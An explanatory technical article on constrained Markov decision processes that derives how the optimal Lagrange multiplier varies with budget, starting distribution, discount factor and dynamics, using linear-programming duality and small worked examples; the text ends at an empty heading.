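# How the optimal Lagrange multiplier of a constrained Markov decision process depends on dynamics, discount factor, starting state and budget

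## Constrained Markov decision processes and the multiplier as a price

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) models an agent that acts step by step, collects reward, and has to keep a second running total, the cost, within a budget. It suits problems in which two aims conflict. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, the basic reference on the subject, developed the theory for controllers that should deliver high throughput while keeping delays and losses low. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gave two everyday examples: a government that wants to limit the spread of a virus while the economy keeps working, and self-driving software that has to balance safety, efficiency and comfort. CMDPs are also common in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from the rewards it receives. There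 the cost often measures something unsafe.

Many practitioners replace the constraint with a penalty on cost. They pick a weight λ and train the agent on reward minus λ times cost, which any standard algorithm can handle. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) describes the search for a good weight as slow and computationally intensive, with a result that is often specific to one domain.

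The theory of CMDPs explains why the result does not carry over. A penalty can replace the constraint only if its weight equals the problem's optimal Lagrange multiplier, λ*. This multiplier is a price, measured in units of reward per unit of cost. It depends on the budget, the starting state, the discount factor and the dynamics. Two environments can therefore have the same reward and cost functions but different multipliers. A weight tuned in the first may then lead to violation in the second, meaning cost above the budget, or to overshoot, meaning cost needlessly below the budget at a loss of reward.

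### The model

A CMDP has a set of states and a set of actions, both finite here. When the agent takes action a in state s, it receives a reward r(s,a) and incurs a cost c(s,a), and the environment moves to state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). The probabilities P are the transition dynamics. An episode begins in state s with probability μ(s), where μ is the starting distribution. The discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, weights the reward and cost t steps after the start by γ^t. A γ near 1 gives the distant future nearly full weight, and γ = 0 counts only the first step.

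A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its expected discounted total reward and cost are

J_r(π) = E[Σ_t γ^t r(s_t,a_t)] and J_c(π) = E[Σ_t γ^t c(s_t,a_t)],

where the expectation runs over the starting state, the agent's random choices and the environment's random transitions. The CMDP is the problem

maximise J_r(π) over all policies, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

in which d is the budget. Its best attainable reward is the optimal value v(d). The constraint concerns an average, so single episodes may cost more than d so long as others cost less.

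Paternain and colleagues illustrate the model with a small grid world. An agent must get from one side to the other over one of two bridges, and the shorter route uses a bridge that the designers regard as unsafe. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step spent elsewhere. The constraint requires it to stay off the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. A designer can state that requirement directly, but it is much harder to guess what penalty for crossing the bridge would produce the same behaviour, because the penalty needed depends on the length of the detour.

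In much of the literature, the constraint instead requires a utility to be at least some threshold. Negating the utility gives the cost, and negating the threshold gives the budget.

### Occupancy measures and the linear programme

J_r and J_c are complicated functions of the policy, since an early action changes every state that follows. They become simple in another set of variables. The occupancy measure of a policy,

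x(s,a) = Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a),

is the expected discounted number of times that the policy visits state s and takes action a there. (Some authors multiply it by 1 − γ so that it sums to one.) Total reward is then the sum of x(s,a) r(s,a) over all state-action pairs, and total cost is the sum of x(s,a) c(s,a). Both are linear in x.

Not every list of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy. The visits have to balance. An agent can be in state s′ because the episode began there, which happens with probability μ(s′), or because it arrived from a state visited one step earlier. The second route carries a factor γ for the extra step. So for every state s′,

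Σ_a x(s′,a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s,a) x(s,a).

Szepesvári shows that these flow equations are also sufficient, meaning that any non-negative x that satisfies them belongs to some policy. That policy chooses action a in state s with probability x(s,a) divided by the total of x over all actions in s. If the total is zero, the agent never visits s, so its choice there does not matter. The policy may have to randomise, but it depends only on the current state, so an agent in a CMDP gains nothing by remembering the past.

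The CMDP is now a linear programme: maximise Σ x(s,a) r(s,a) over x ≥ 0, subject to the flow equations and to Σ x(s,a) c(s,a) ≤ d. Like every linear programme it has a dual, a second programme with one variable for each constraint of the first. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, write out both. With a cost and a budget in place of their utilities and thresholds, the dual is to

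minimise Σ_s μ(s) V(s) + λd over all V and all λ ≥ 0,

subject to V(s) ≥ r(s,a) − λc(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) V(s′) for every state s and action a.

The variable λ corresponds to the cost constraint, and V(s) to the flow equation of state s. For a fixed λ, the inequalities require V(s) to be at least the penalised reward of any action plus the discounted expected V of the next state. The smallest V that satisfies them is V_λ, the optimal value function of the penalised problem, which is the ordinary decision process with reward r − λc and no constraint.

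| Ingredient | Place in the linear programme | Place in the dual |
|---|---|---|
| Starting distribution μ | Right-hand side of the flow equations | Objective |
| Budget d | Right-hand side of the cost constraint | Objective |
| Dynamics P and discount factor γ | Coefficients of the flow equations | Coefficients of the inequalities |
| Reward r | Objective | Right-hand side of the inequalities |
| Cost c | Coefficients of the cost constraint | Inequalities, multiplied by λ |

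Tercan and Ozay point out that the starting distribution μ appears only in the dual's objective and does not affect its feasible set. The same holds for the budget d. Changing μ or d leaves V_λ(s) the same for every state s and weight λ, and changes only how the objective adds up these values. Changing P or γ alters V_λ itself. Either kind of change can move the λ that minimizes the objective.

### The Lagrangian and the dual function

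The Lagrangian of the CMDP is

L(π,λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

It charges the policy λ for each unit of cost above the budget and credits it with λ for each unit below. The term λd does not depend on the policy, so a policy that maximises the Lagrangian for a given λ is exactly a policy that is optimal for the penalised problem. The dual function records the maximum:

g(λ) = max over π of [J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)].

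The dual function g(λ) equals Σ_s μ(s) V_λ(s) + λd, which is the dual programme's objective after minimising over V. An optimal multiplier λ* minimises g over λ ≥ 0.

No value of g can lie below v(d). A policy within the budget has J_c(π) − d ≤ 0, so the Lagrangian credits it with something or nothing, and L(π,λ) ≥ J_r(π). Applying this to the best such policy gives g(λ) ≥ v(d) for every λ. The difference between the smallest value of g and v(d) is the duality gap. In a CMDP the gap is zero:

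v(d) = min over λ ≥ 0 of g(λ).

The duality gap is zero even though J_r is not a concave function of the policy, and non-concave problems often have a gap. *Finite-Time Complexity of Online Primal-Dual Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2021) attributes this result to Theorem 3.6 of Altman's book, under the Slater condition that some policy satisfies the constraint strictly. Paternain and colleagues proved it for continuous state and action spaces, with bounded rewards and the same condition. Their proof uses occupancy measures. For any two budgets, a weighted average of the best policies' occupancy measures is also the occupancy measure of some policy, because the set of occupancy measures is convex. Reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure x, so this policy's reward and cost are the same weighted averages of the original two policies' rewards and costs. The best reward at the averaged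 budget is therefore at least the average of the two best rewards, which makes v a concave function of the budget. By a standard theorem of convex analysis, concavity and the Slater condition together imply that the duality gap is zero. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities in each state would not prove concavity, because the resulting reward need not be the average of the two.

In the finite case linear programming gives the same conclusion with less. As *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2012) observes, linear programming duality does not depend on the Slater condition. What the condition secures is a bound on the multiplier. Suppose some policy π₀ has cost at most d − ξ, with ξ > 0. Then v(d) = g(λ*) ≥ L(π₀,λ*) ≥ J_r(π₀) + λ*ξ, and hence

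λ* ≤ (v(d) − J_r(π₀)) / ξ.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) state this bound in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*. They also note that one can check the Slater condition by solving an ordinary decision process whose only objective is to do as well as possible on the constraint. Without the condition, the set of optimal multipliers can be unbounded.

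Zero duality gap has two consequences for an optimal policy π* of the CMDP. The chain

v(d) = g(λ*) ≥ J_r(π*) − λ*(J_c(π*) − d) ≥ J_r(π*) = v(d)

begins and ends with the same number, so both inequalities are equalities. Equality in the first means that π* is optimal for the penalised problem at weight λ*. Equality in the second gives λ*(J_c(π*) − d) = 0, a relation known as complementary slackness. If λ* is positive, an optimal policy spends the budget exactly. If an optimal policy leaves some of the budget unspent, the multiplier is zero, and relaxing the budget further would gain nothing.

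The same reasoning shows in what sense λ* is a price. Any policy at all satisfies L(π,λ*) ≤ g(λ*) = v(d), which rearranges to

J_r(π) ≤ v(d) + λ*(J_c(π) − d).

A policy that exceeds the budget d by one unit can beat the constrained optimum by at most λ*, and a policy that stays one unit under the budget must fall short of that optimum by at least λ*. Equivalently, λ* is the slope at d of v, the optimal value as a function of the budget, if v is differentiable there.

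### Which side of the multiplier a weight lies on

Suppose a designer fixes a weight λ and the agent solves the penalised problem exactly. Let C(λ) be the expected discounted cost of the policies that are optimal at that weight. When several policies tie, C(λ) is an interval, because their occupancy measures can be mixed in any proportion.

Whatever the weight λ, a policy that is optimal for the penalised problem also solves some constrained problem. This is true of Lagrange multipliers in general. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (Everett, 1963) calls the method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is a true solution, even for functions without derivatives. In a CMDP, suppose π is optimal at weight λ and another policy has no higher cost. That policy cannot earn more reward, because it would then beat π in the penalised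 problem. So π is the best policy for a budget of J_c(π), but J_c(π) may not be the intended budget. Similarly, Paternain and colleagues note that constraints and penalties trace the same frontier of trade-offs between reward and cost, but that the correspondence between a given weight and a given threshold is not straightforward.

With a single constraint, the direction of the error is easy to determine. For a fixed policy, L(π,λ) is a straight line in λ with slope d − J_c(π). The dual function is the maximum of these lines at each λ, so it is convex, and its slope at λ is d − J_c(π), where π is an optimal policy for that λ. At a kink, several policies tie and each gives one of the slopes. Paternain and colleagues use this fact, a case of Danskin's theorem, to compute the slope of the dual function from the cost of the trained policy.

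The comparison rule is therefore that every policy that is optimal for the penalised problem has a cost above d if λ is below every optimal multiplier, and a cost below d if λ is above every optimal multiplier.

To prove it, take a weight λ that is not an optimal multiplier, a policy π that is optimal at λ, and any optimal multiplier λ*. The value of π's line at λ* cannot exceed g(λ*), so

g(λ*) ≥ L(π,λ*) = g(λ) − (λ* − λ)(J_c(π) − d).

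Rearranging gives

(λ* − λ)(J_c(π) − d) ≥ g(λ) − g(λ*) > 0,

where the last step holds because λ* minimises g and λ does not. The two factors on the left must have the same sign. If λ < λ*, then J_c(π) > d, and if λ > λ*, then J_c(π) < d.

A weight that is too low therefore always violates the constraint. A weight that is too high always leaves part of the budget unused, and when λ* is positive this also loses reward, because complementary slackness requires an optimal policy to use the whole budget. The optimal multipliers may fill an interval, in which case g is constant on it and any weight strictly inside gives a cost of exactly d. A designer then has some room for error, which disappears if the optimal multiplier is unique.

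An exact solution of the penalised problem is a strong assumption for a trained agent. Paternain and colleagues prove a version of the inequality for an agent whose penalised return falls short of the maximum by at most δ. The right-hand side becomes g(λ) − g(λ*) − δ. The direction of the error is then certain only if g(λ) exceeds its minimum by more than δ, so a weight close to λ* may give a cost on either side of the budget. With several constraints, the left-hand side becomes a sum over constraints, and the inequality shows only that this sum is positive. At least one cost must be off budget in the direction its weight would suggest, but the inequality does not identify which one.

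For a single constraint, the rule implies that the effect of any change of environment depends only on whether the old weight lies below, among or above the optimal multipliers of the new problem. This applies to changes in the budget, starting distribution, discount factor or dynamics.

### A two-state example

Szepesvári gives an example with two states, left and right, that is small enough to work by hand. In the left state, the agent can stay, with reward 0 and cost 0, or move right, with reward 1 and cost 1. In the right state, it can only stay, with reward 1 and cost −1, which offsets cost elsewhere. Szepesvári's version replaces the cost with a second reward of opposite sign and uses a threshold of zero. The budget is d = 0 and the discount factor is γ = 0, so only the first step counts.

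Let β be the probability that the agent starts in the left state, and p the probability that it stays there if it does. Then

J_r = β(1 − p) + (1 − β) = 1 − βp,

J_c = β(1 − p) − (1 − β) = 2β − 1 − βp.

Reward falls as p rises, so the optimal policy uses the smallest p the budget allows, which is (2β − 1)/β for β above one half. With β = 0.75, the agent stays left with probability 2/3, earns 1 − 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5 and has zero cost. It stays left in half of all episodes, moves right in a quarter and starts on the right in the remaining quarter, so the cost of the moves and the saving on the right cancel.

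The penalised problem is simpler still. In the left state, moving earns 1 − λ and staying earns 0. The agent moves whenever λ is below 1 and stays whenever λ is above 1. The dual function is therefore

g(λ) = 1 − 0.5λ for λ ≤ 1, and g(λ) = 0.25 + 0.25λ for λ ≥ 1.

The dual function reaches its minimum of 0.5 at λ* = 1. This equals the best reward within the budget, so the duality gap is zero, as expected. The slopes to the left and right of the minimum, −0.5 and 0.25, each equal the budget minus the cost of the policy that is optimal on that side.

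| Weight λ | Best action in the left state | Cost J_c (budget 0) | Reward J_r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Move right | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | Either, or any mixture | −0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 1 |
| 1.1 | Stay left | −0.25 | 0.25 |

With a weight just below 1, the agent exceeds the budget by 0.5 and earns 0.5 more reward than the constrained optimum. With a weight just above 1, it stays 0.25 under budget and earns only 0.25, half of what the budget allows. In both cases, reward differs from the constrained optimum by 1 per unit of cost, which matches the price of 1. The constrained-optimal policy maximises the weighted objective only at a weight of exactly 1, and even there it ties with all the others, because it has to randomise.

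The example also shows that a slightly suboptimal agent can meet the budget even when the optimal policy for the same λ violates it. At λ = 0.9 the optimal penalised return, leaving out the constant term λd, is 0.55. An agent that stayed left with probability 2/3 would get 0.5 and meet the budget exactly. The difference of 0.05 is also the amount by which g(0.9) exceeds the minimum of g. A designer who watched that agent might conclude that 0.9 was a safe weight, but further training on the same penalised reward would push the cost over the budget.

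## How the multiplier depends on the cost budget

In the two-state example, λ* is 1 at any budget strictly between −0.25 and 0.5, including 0. Above 0.5, the agent can always move right without breaking the constraint, so λ* drops to 0. In every finite CMDP, as the budget grows, λ* stays constant for a while, falls suddenly, and stays constant again. This follows from the shape of v(d), the best reward attainable at budget d.

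### The multiplier as a slope

A deterministic policy picks a single action in each state, and a finite CMDP has only finitely many such policies. The occupancy measure of any policy is a weighted average of the occupancy measures of deterministic ones. This is a theorem in Altman's book, and *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Zadorojniy and Shwartz, 2005) starts from it. Each policy can be plotted as a point, with its cost on the horizontal axis and its reward on the vertical axis. Because cost and reward are linear in the occupancy measure, the points for all policies, including randomised ones, fill the smallest convex polygon that contains the deterministic policies' points. The value v(d) is the highest reward in this polygon at a cost of at most d, so v is concave and piecewise linear. As d grows, v rises along straight segments, each less steep than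 the one before, until d reaches the lowest cost at which a policy can achieve the maximum reward, and then stays level.

The optimal multipliers are the slopes of this graph. The previous section showed that J_r(π) ≤ v(d) + λ*(J_c(π) − d) for every policy π. Applied to the best policy for some other budget d′, this gives

v(d′) ≤ v(d) + λ*(d′ − d).

The straight line through the point (d, v(d)) with slope λ* therefore never runs below the graph of v. Conversely, if the line through that point with slope λ ≥ 0 never runs below the graph, then J_r(π) ≤ v(J_c(π)) ≤ v(d) + λ(J_c(π) − d) for every policy π, so g(λ) ≤ v(d). Since g is never below v(d), λ minimises g. If d lies in the interior of a straight segment of the graph, only one such line exists, and λ* is the slope of that segment. If d is at a kink, the optimal multipliers form the whole interval between the slopes of the two adjoining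 segments. The lecture slides *Sensitivity Analysis for LPs* prove the same correspondence between slopes and dual solutions for linear programmes in general.

The line also gives an upper bound on the optimal value at any other budget. Tercan and Ozay point out that this bound follows from the dual solution at one budget, without a second optimisation. It is exact only while the new budget stays on the same segment. Beyond that, it overestimates the optimal value, because v flattens.

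Sun and Pappas (2026), in *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage*, solved such a problem exactly. In their CMDP, two sensors report on three changing sources over a shared radio link, and a scheduler decides in each slot which sensor reports on which source, if any. The scheduler minimises the long-run average cost of acting on wrong information, subject to limits on how often the sensors transmit. The problem has 729 states and six actions, which is small enough for linear programming. As the multiplier on transmissions rose, the transmission frequency fell in steps, with one plateau for each linear piece of the dual function. The budget of 0.5 transmissions per slot lay strictly between two plateaus, so no deterministic policy that was optimal for some multiplier used exactly the budget.

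λ* changes in steps because the CMDP has finitely many states and actions. Paternain and colleagues' proof that v is concave also covers continuous states and actions, where v may be a smooth curve and λ* may fall gradually. In a large finite CMDP, λ* can also seem to fall gradually, because v may have so many kinks that each step is tiny.

Concavity depends on whether the agent can randomise. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues against fixed penalties in deep learning, gives an example without randomisation. The task is to minimise cos x over x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some ε between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε, but no penalty on sin x produces it. Every coefficient below 1 leads to x = π/2, which violates the constraint, and every coefficient above 1 leads to x = 0, which leaves the whole budget unused. If x could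 be chosen at random from these two end points, choosing π/2 with probability ε would meet the constraint on average and give a lower expected cos x than arcsin ε does. The best attainable value would then be a straight line in ε, with a multiplier of 1 throughout. Allowing randomised policies guarantees concavity in a CMDP.

### A menu of three options

A problem with one state and one step shows how much the budget matters. The agent can rest (reward 0, cost 0), walk (reward 4, cost 1) or run (reward 6, cost 3), and it may choose among these at random.

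For a budget between 0 and 1, the agent does best by walking with probability d and resting otherwise, so v(d) = 4d. Between 1 and 3 it mixes walking and running, and v(d) = 4 + (d − 1). Above 3 it always runs, and v(d) = 6. The multiplier λ* is therefore 4 in the first range, 1 in the second and 0 in the third.

Suppose a designer sets a penalty of 2 per unit of cost. Resting is then worth 0, walking 4 − 2 = 2, and running 6 − 6 = 0. The agent therefore walks, at a cost of 1. Its choice is the same for any budget because the budget does not enter this calculation.

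| Budget d | Best reward v(d) | λ* | Result of a penalty of 2 (cost 1, reward 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | Violation by 0.5 |
| 1 | 4 | Anything from 1 to 4 | On budget and optimal |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | Overshoot by 1, at a loss of 1 in reward |
| 3 | 6 | Anything from 0 to 1 | Overshoot by 2, at a loss of 2 in reward |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | Overshoot by 3, at a loss of 2 in reward |

The results are consistent with the comparison rule. A penalty of 2 is too low for a budget of 0.5, where λ* is 4, and too high for a budget of 2, where λ* is 1.

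C(λ), the cost of the optimal policies at weight λ, is also a staircase. It is 3 for weights below 1, 1 for weights between 1 and 4, and 0 for weights above 4. Raising the penalty from 1.1 to 3.9 does not change the agent's behaviour, but raising it further to 4.1 makes the agent stop walking. Ramirez and colleagues list this kind of non-linearity as one reason penalty coefficients are hard to tune. Each flat part of one staircase corresponds to a jump in the other. At the kink d = 1, any weight between 1 and 4 works, so a rough guess is enough. At d = 2, the only candidate is a weight of exactly 1, where walking and running tie.

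*Model-based Constrained MDP for Budget Allocation in Sequential Incentive Marketing* (2023) gives a test for whether the multiplier is zero. λ* is positive if the highest-cost policy exceeds the budget, and zero if it does not. The condition for zero always holds, but the condition for a positive λ* assumes that no policy within the budget earns as much as the highest-cost one. That is plausible when the cost is money spent on incentives, but it can fail in other settings. If the menu had a fourth option with reward 5 and cost 10, the highest-cost policy would exceed a budget of 4, yet λ* would still be 0 because running earns more and fits within the budget.

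### Why the multiplier is constant between jumps

Linear programming explains the steps, and the explanation extends to the other ingredients of the problem. The programme for a CMDP with n states has n flow equations and one cost constraint. Any linear programme with an optimal solution has one with no more positive variables than constraints, so here at most n + 1. Suppose that the agent visits every state and that the budget binds. Each state then has at least one positive variable, which leaves at most one extra. The agent therefore randomises in at most one state, between two actions. Zadorojniy and Shwartz cite the general version from Altman's book, which says that with K constraints, some optimal policy uses at most K such randomisations.

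Call the n + 1 state-action pairs with positive occupancy the active pairs. In the language of linear programming they form a basis. By complementary slackness, the dual inequality of each active pair holds with equality:

V(s) = r(s,a) − λc(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) V(s′) for every active pair (s,a).

These n + 1 equations have n + 1 unknowns, the n values V(s) and λ. They contain the rewards, costs, dynamics and discount factor, but not the budget d or the starting distribution μ. Changing d or μ therefore does not change λ* as long as the same pairs stay active.

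How often the agent uses each active pair does change. These occupancy measures solve the flow equations and the cost constraint, which have the starting distribution μ and the budget d on their right-hand sides, so they vary linearly with both. The active pairs remain optimal until the occupancy measure of one of them reaches zero. Beyond that point the agent needs a different set of pairs, and λ* may jump.

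In the menu example, the active pairs for budgets d between 0 and 1 are resting and walking, so V = 0 and V = 4 − λ, which gives λ* = 4. The probability of resting is 1 − d, which falls to zero at d = 1. Running then replaces resting, and the equations become V = 4 − λ and V = 6 − 3λ, which give λ* = 1.

The equations also have a direct reading. Let s₀ be the state in which the agent randomises between actions a and b, and let π_a and π_b be the two deterministic policies that always take a or always take b there and otherwise agree with the optimal policy. Both are optimal for the penalised problem at weight λ*, so their penalised returns are equal. Hence

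λ* = (J_r(π_b) − J_r(π_a)) / (J_c(π_b) − J_c(π_a)).

The multiplier is the extra reward per unit of extra cost in the one choice that the budget leaves undecided. A change in μ can make the agent reach s₀ more or less often, but this scales the extra reward and the extra cost by the same factor, so their ratio does not change.

Zadorojniy and Shwartz use this structure to study when a policy remains optimal as the budget changes. They prove that if a new policy uses no action that the old optimal policy avoided, then the new policy is optimal for a budget equal to its own cost. The proof uses the same dual solution, and therefore the same multiplier, for both policies. With one constraint, an agent can therefore cover a range of budgets by adjusting a single mixing probability. If the new policy does use an action the old one avoided, it can fail to be optimal for its own cost, even when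 the change is small. For example, at a budget of 0.5, the best policy on the menu rests half the time and walks half the time. If the agent shifts one percentage point from walking to running, its cost becomes 0.52 and its reward 2.02, but mixing only rest and walk at the same cost would earn 2.08.

Changes in the dynamics or the discount factor work differently because P and γ are coefficients in the equations that determine λ*. While the same state-action pairs stay active, Cramer's rule gives λ* as a ratio of two polynomials in γ and the transition probabilities, so λ* varies smoothly with them. A change in P or γ can make the active pairs suboptimal either by driving a pair's occupancy measure to zero or by violating the dual inequality of an unused action, which then becomes worth taking. A change in d or μ can only do the first, since the dual inequalities contain neither quantity.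 Altman and Shwartz (1991), in *Sensitivity of constrained Markov decision processes*, used a generic linear programme to study how the optimal value and policy respond to the discount factor, the transition matrix and the costs.

λ* can stay the same when the active pairs change. Suppose the menu also had a jogging option with reward 5 and cost 2. The agent could then mix walking and jogging for budgets up to d = 2, and jogging and running for larger ones. λ* would be 1 on both sides of d = 2, because the three options lie on one line when reward is plotted against cost.

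### An upper bound from a policy with slack

An exact value of λ* requires a solution of the CMDP, but any policy π̄ with J_c(π̄) < d limits it from above. With the policy's actual slack in the denominator, the Slater bound of the previous section reads

λ* ≤ (v(d) − J_r(π̄)) / (d − J_c(π̄)).

On the graph, the right-hand side is the slope of the line from the point for π̄ to (d, v(d)). Because v is concave, its slope at d cannot exceed the slope of this line. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, prove the slightly stronger result that every weight λ with g(λ) ≤ a is at most (a − J_r(π̄)) / (d − J_c(π̄)). This bound therefore also applies to weights that only nearly minimise the dual function.

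A cruder version needs no knowledge of v(d). If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy's total is below 0 or above 1/(1 − γ), so the numerator is at most 1/(1 − γ). Let ζ be the largest slack that any policy can achieve, that is, d minus the lowest attainable cost. Then

λ* ≤ 1 / ((1 − γ)ζ),

which is the form that *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proves.

How tight the bound is depends on the policy. At a budget of 2 on the menu, resting has the most slack and gives a bound of 5/2 = 2.5. Walking has half as much slack but gives (5 − 4)/1 = 1, which is exactly λ*. The crude version, adjusted for rewards of up to 6, gives 6/2 = 3. The differences grow as the budget shrinks. At d = 0.1 the crude bound is 60, while resting gives 0.4/0.1 = 4, which is exactly λ*. In a finite CMDP the graph of v has finitely many segments, so λ* is at most the slope of the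 steepest one whenever there is any slack. The set of optimal multipliers can extend to infinity only when d equals the lowest attainable cost.

### Units and scaling

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls the optimal multipliers "conversion factors" between one kind of reward and another, so their size depends on the units. Multiplying all rewards by 100, for example by counting cents instead of dollars, makes every slope of v, and hence λ*, 100 times as large. Multiplying all costs and the budget by 10 divides λ* by 10. Both changes leave the constrained problem the same, but a penalty left at its old value will be wrong.

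Scaling the costs but not the budget also changes which policies the budget allows. On the menu with a budget of 2, λ* is 1. If all costs double and the budget stays at 2, the constraint is equivalent to a budget of 1 under the original costs. A budget of 1 is at a kink, where λ* can take any value from 1 to 4 under the original costs. Doubling the costs halves these values, so λ* now ranges from 0.5 to 2.

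Adding a constant k to the reward of every step does not change λ*, because it raises every policy's total by k/(1 − γ), which shifts the graph of v up without changing its slopes. Multiplying all discounted totals by 1 − γ, as Zadorojniy and Shwartz do, also leaves λ* unchanged, because it scales reward, cost and budget by the same factor.

Ramirez and colleagues argue that a penalty coefficient has no meaning on its own, because it only weights one quantity against others that may have different units, and that it has no obvious starting value. A constraint level has the same units as the quantity it limits, and they expect it to transfer more naturally between tasks. In a CMDP, a designer can therefore often take the budget d directly from the requirement, but has to compute λ*.

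### Several budgets

With more than one constraint, each budget d_i has its own multiplier λ_i, and v is a concave function of all the budgets together. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) analyses how the optimal reward varies with several budgets, using the same argument as above, that an optimal policy maximises the Lagrangian at λ*. If only one budget grows, its own multiplier still cannot rise, but the others can rise or fall.

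Consider an agent that either rests, with no reward and no cost, or works, with a reward of 1 and one unit each of two different costs, such as energy and wear. With both budgets at most 1, it can work with probability min(d₁, d₂), so

v(d₁, d₂) = min(d₁, d₂).

If d₁ = 0.5 and d₂ = 0.8, the energy budget is the bottleneck, and the multipliers are (1, 0). If the energy budget rises to 0.9, wear becomes the bottleneck and the multipliers become (0, 1). The multiplier on wear has risen even though the wear constraint is unchanged. The opposite happens when the budgets are substitutes. If the agent has two ways of earning 1, one that uses only energy and one that causes only wear, then v = min(d₁ + d₂, 1). Raising the energy budget until the sum passes 1 lowers both multipliers from 1 to 0.

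Sun and Pappas observed one multiplier replacing another in their sensor problem, which limits both total transmissions and the transmissions of each sensor. They held the overall limit at 0.5 and the limit for sensor 2 at 0.3, and varied the limit for sensor 1. As the limit for sensor 1 rose past 0.2, where the two sensor limits add up to the overall limit, its multiplier fell from 3.86 to 0 and the multiplier for the overall limit rose from 0 to 3.86. Below 0.2, the sensor limits already guarantee that the overall limit is met, so the overall limit's multiplier is 0. Each transmission by sensor 1 counts towards both limits, so its penalty is the sum of the two multipliers, which was 3.86 on both sides of the jump.

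With several constraints, the comparison rule does not hold for each one separately. For example, the agent with an energy budget of 0.5 and a wear budget of 0.8 has a multiplier of 1 for energy and 0 for wear. In the penalised problem, it works if its two penalties add up to less than 1 and rests if they add up to more.

| Penalties (energy, wear) | What the agent does | Energy (budget 0.5) | Wear (budget 0.8) |
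|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.6) | Rests | 0, although its penalty is below λ₁* = 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.3) | Works | 1 | 1, although its penalty is above λ₂* = 0 |

When both penalties are 0.6, the agent uses none of the energy budget, even though the energy penalty is below its multiplier. When the penalties are 0.5 and 0.3, wear exceeds its budget, even though the wear penalty is above its multiplier.

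With several budgets, the Slater bound still holds, but it applies to the sum of the multipliers. If some policy π̄ keeps every cost at least ξ below its budget, that sum is at most (v − J_r(π̄))/ξ. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) states this for normalised rewards, and Sun and Pappas use it to limit the region their algorithm searches.

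Within that region, adjusting one penalty at a time may not find the optimum. Sun and Pappas note that such a search can fail because the dual function has kinks, and it does fail for the agent with two budgets. At an energy penalty of 0 and a wear penalty of 1, the dual function is 0.8. Raising either penalty increases it, as does lowering the wear penalty, and the energy penalty can't go below zero. The search stops there, although the minimum is 0.5, at an energy penalty of 1 and a wear penalty of 0. Reaching that minimum without first increasing the dual function requires raising the energy penalty and lowering the wear penalty at the same time.

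## How the multiplier depends on where the agent starts

In an ordinary Markov decision process, one policy is optimal from every starting state, because the best action in a state depends only on what can follow, not on where the episode began. CMDPs do not have this property, because the budget limits the average cost over all episodes. The cost an agent can incur when it starts in one state therefore depends on how often it starts in the others and how much cost it incurs in those episodes.

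In the two-state example of the first section, the best probability of staying left is 2/3 when the probability β of starting there is 0.75, and 8/9 when β is 0.9. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses this dependence to show that a CMDP may have no stationary policy that is optimal from every start. The multiplier is less sensitive to β, remaining 1 for every β strictly between 0.5 and 1 because the same state-action pairs stay active. It is 0 when β is below 0.5, because the agent can then always move right without exceeding the budget.

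### Starting probabilities as weights on cost

For a fixed weight λ, the penalised problem is an ordinary decision process, so it does have a policy that is optimal from every start. Changing μ leaves that policy optimal and changes only its average cost. If C_s(λ) is the expected discounted cost of the penalised optimum when the episode begins in state s, then

C(λ) = Σ_s μ(s) C_s(λ).

The optimal multiplier is the weight λ at which C(λ), the expected cost averaged over starting states, meets the budget d or jumps across it. If episodes begin more often in states from which the agent incurs high costs, C(λ) rises, and the multiplier may have to increase to bring it back to d.

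This limits how far λ* can move. Each possible starting state defines a CMDP in which every episode begins in that state and the budget is still d. If each of these single-start problems has a policy within the budget, then every optimal multiplier for the mixture μ lies between their lowest and highest optimal multipliers.

To prove this, first suppose that a weight λ is below all the single-start multipliers. By the comparison rule, any optimal policy for the penalised problem has a cost above d from each start, and so above d on average. If λ were an optimal multiplier for μ, the constrained optimum would be one of these policies, but its cost is at most d. Now suppose that λ is above all the single-start multipliers. Every optimal policy for the penalised problem then has a cost below d from each start, and so below d on average. But if λ were an optimal multiplier for μ, complementary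 slackness would require one of these policies to have an average cost of exactly d, because λ is positive.

With only two starting states, making the one with the higher multiplier more frequent can raise λ* or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. At any weight between the two multipliers, the agent's cost is at least d from that state and at most d from the other, so making that state more frequent cannot lower the average cost.

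The upper limit fails if the agent cannot meet the budget from one of the starting states, because the multiplier of that single-start problem is in effect infinite. The mixture may still be feasible, since the agent can stay far enough under the budget from other starting states to offset the excess.

The constrained optimum also divides the budget among the starts. Let d_s be the cost of the optimal policy from start s, so that the d_s average to the total cost. The policy is optimal for the penalised problem from s at weight λ*, and its cost from s is exactly d_s, so λ* is also an optimal multiplier for the problem that begins in s with budget d_s. The optimal policy allocates more of the budget to starts where extra cost raises reward a lot and less to the others, so that the same multiplier applies at every start.

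### An example with two starts

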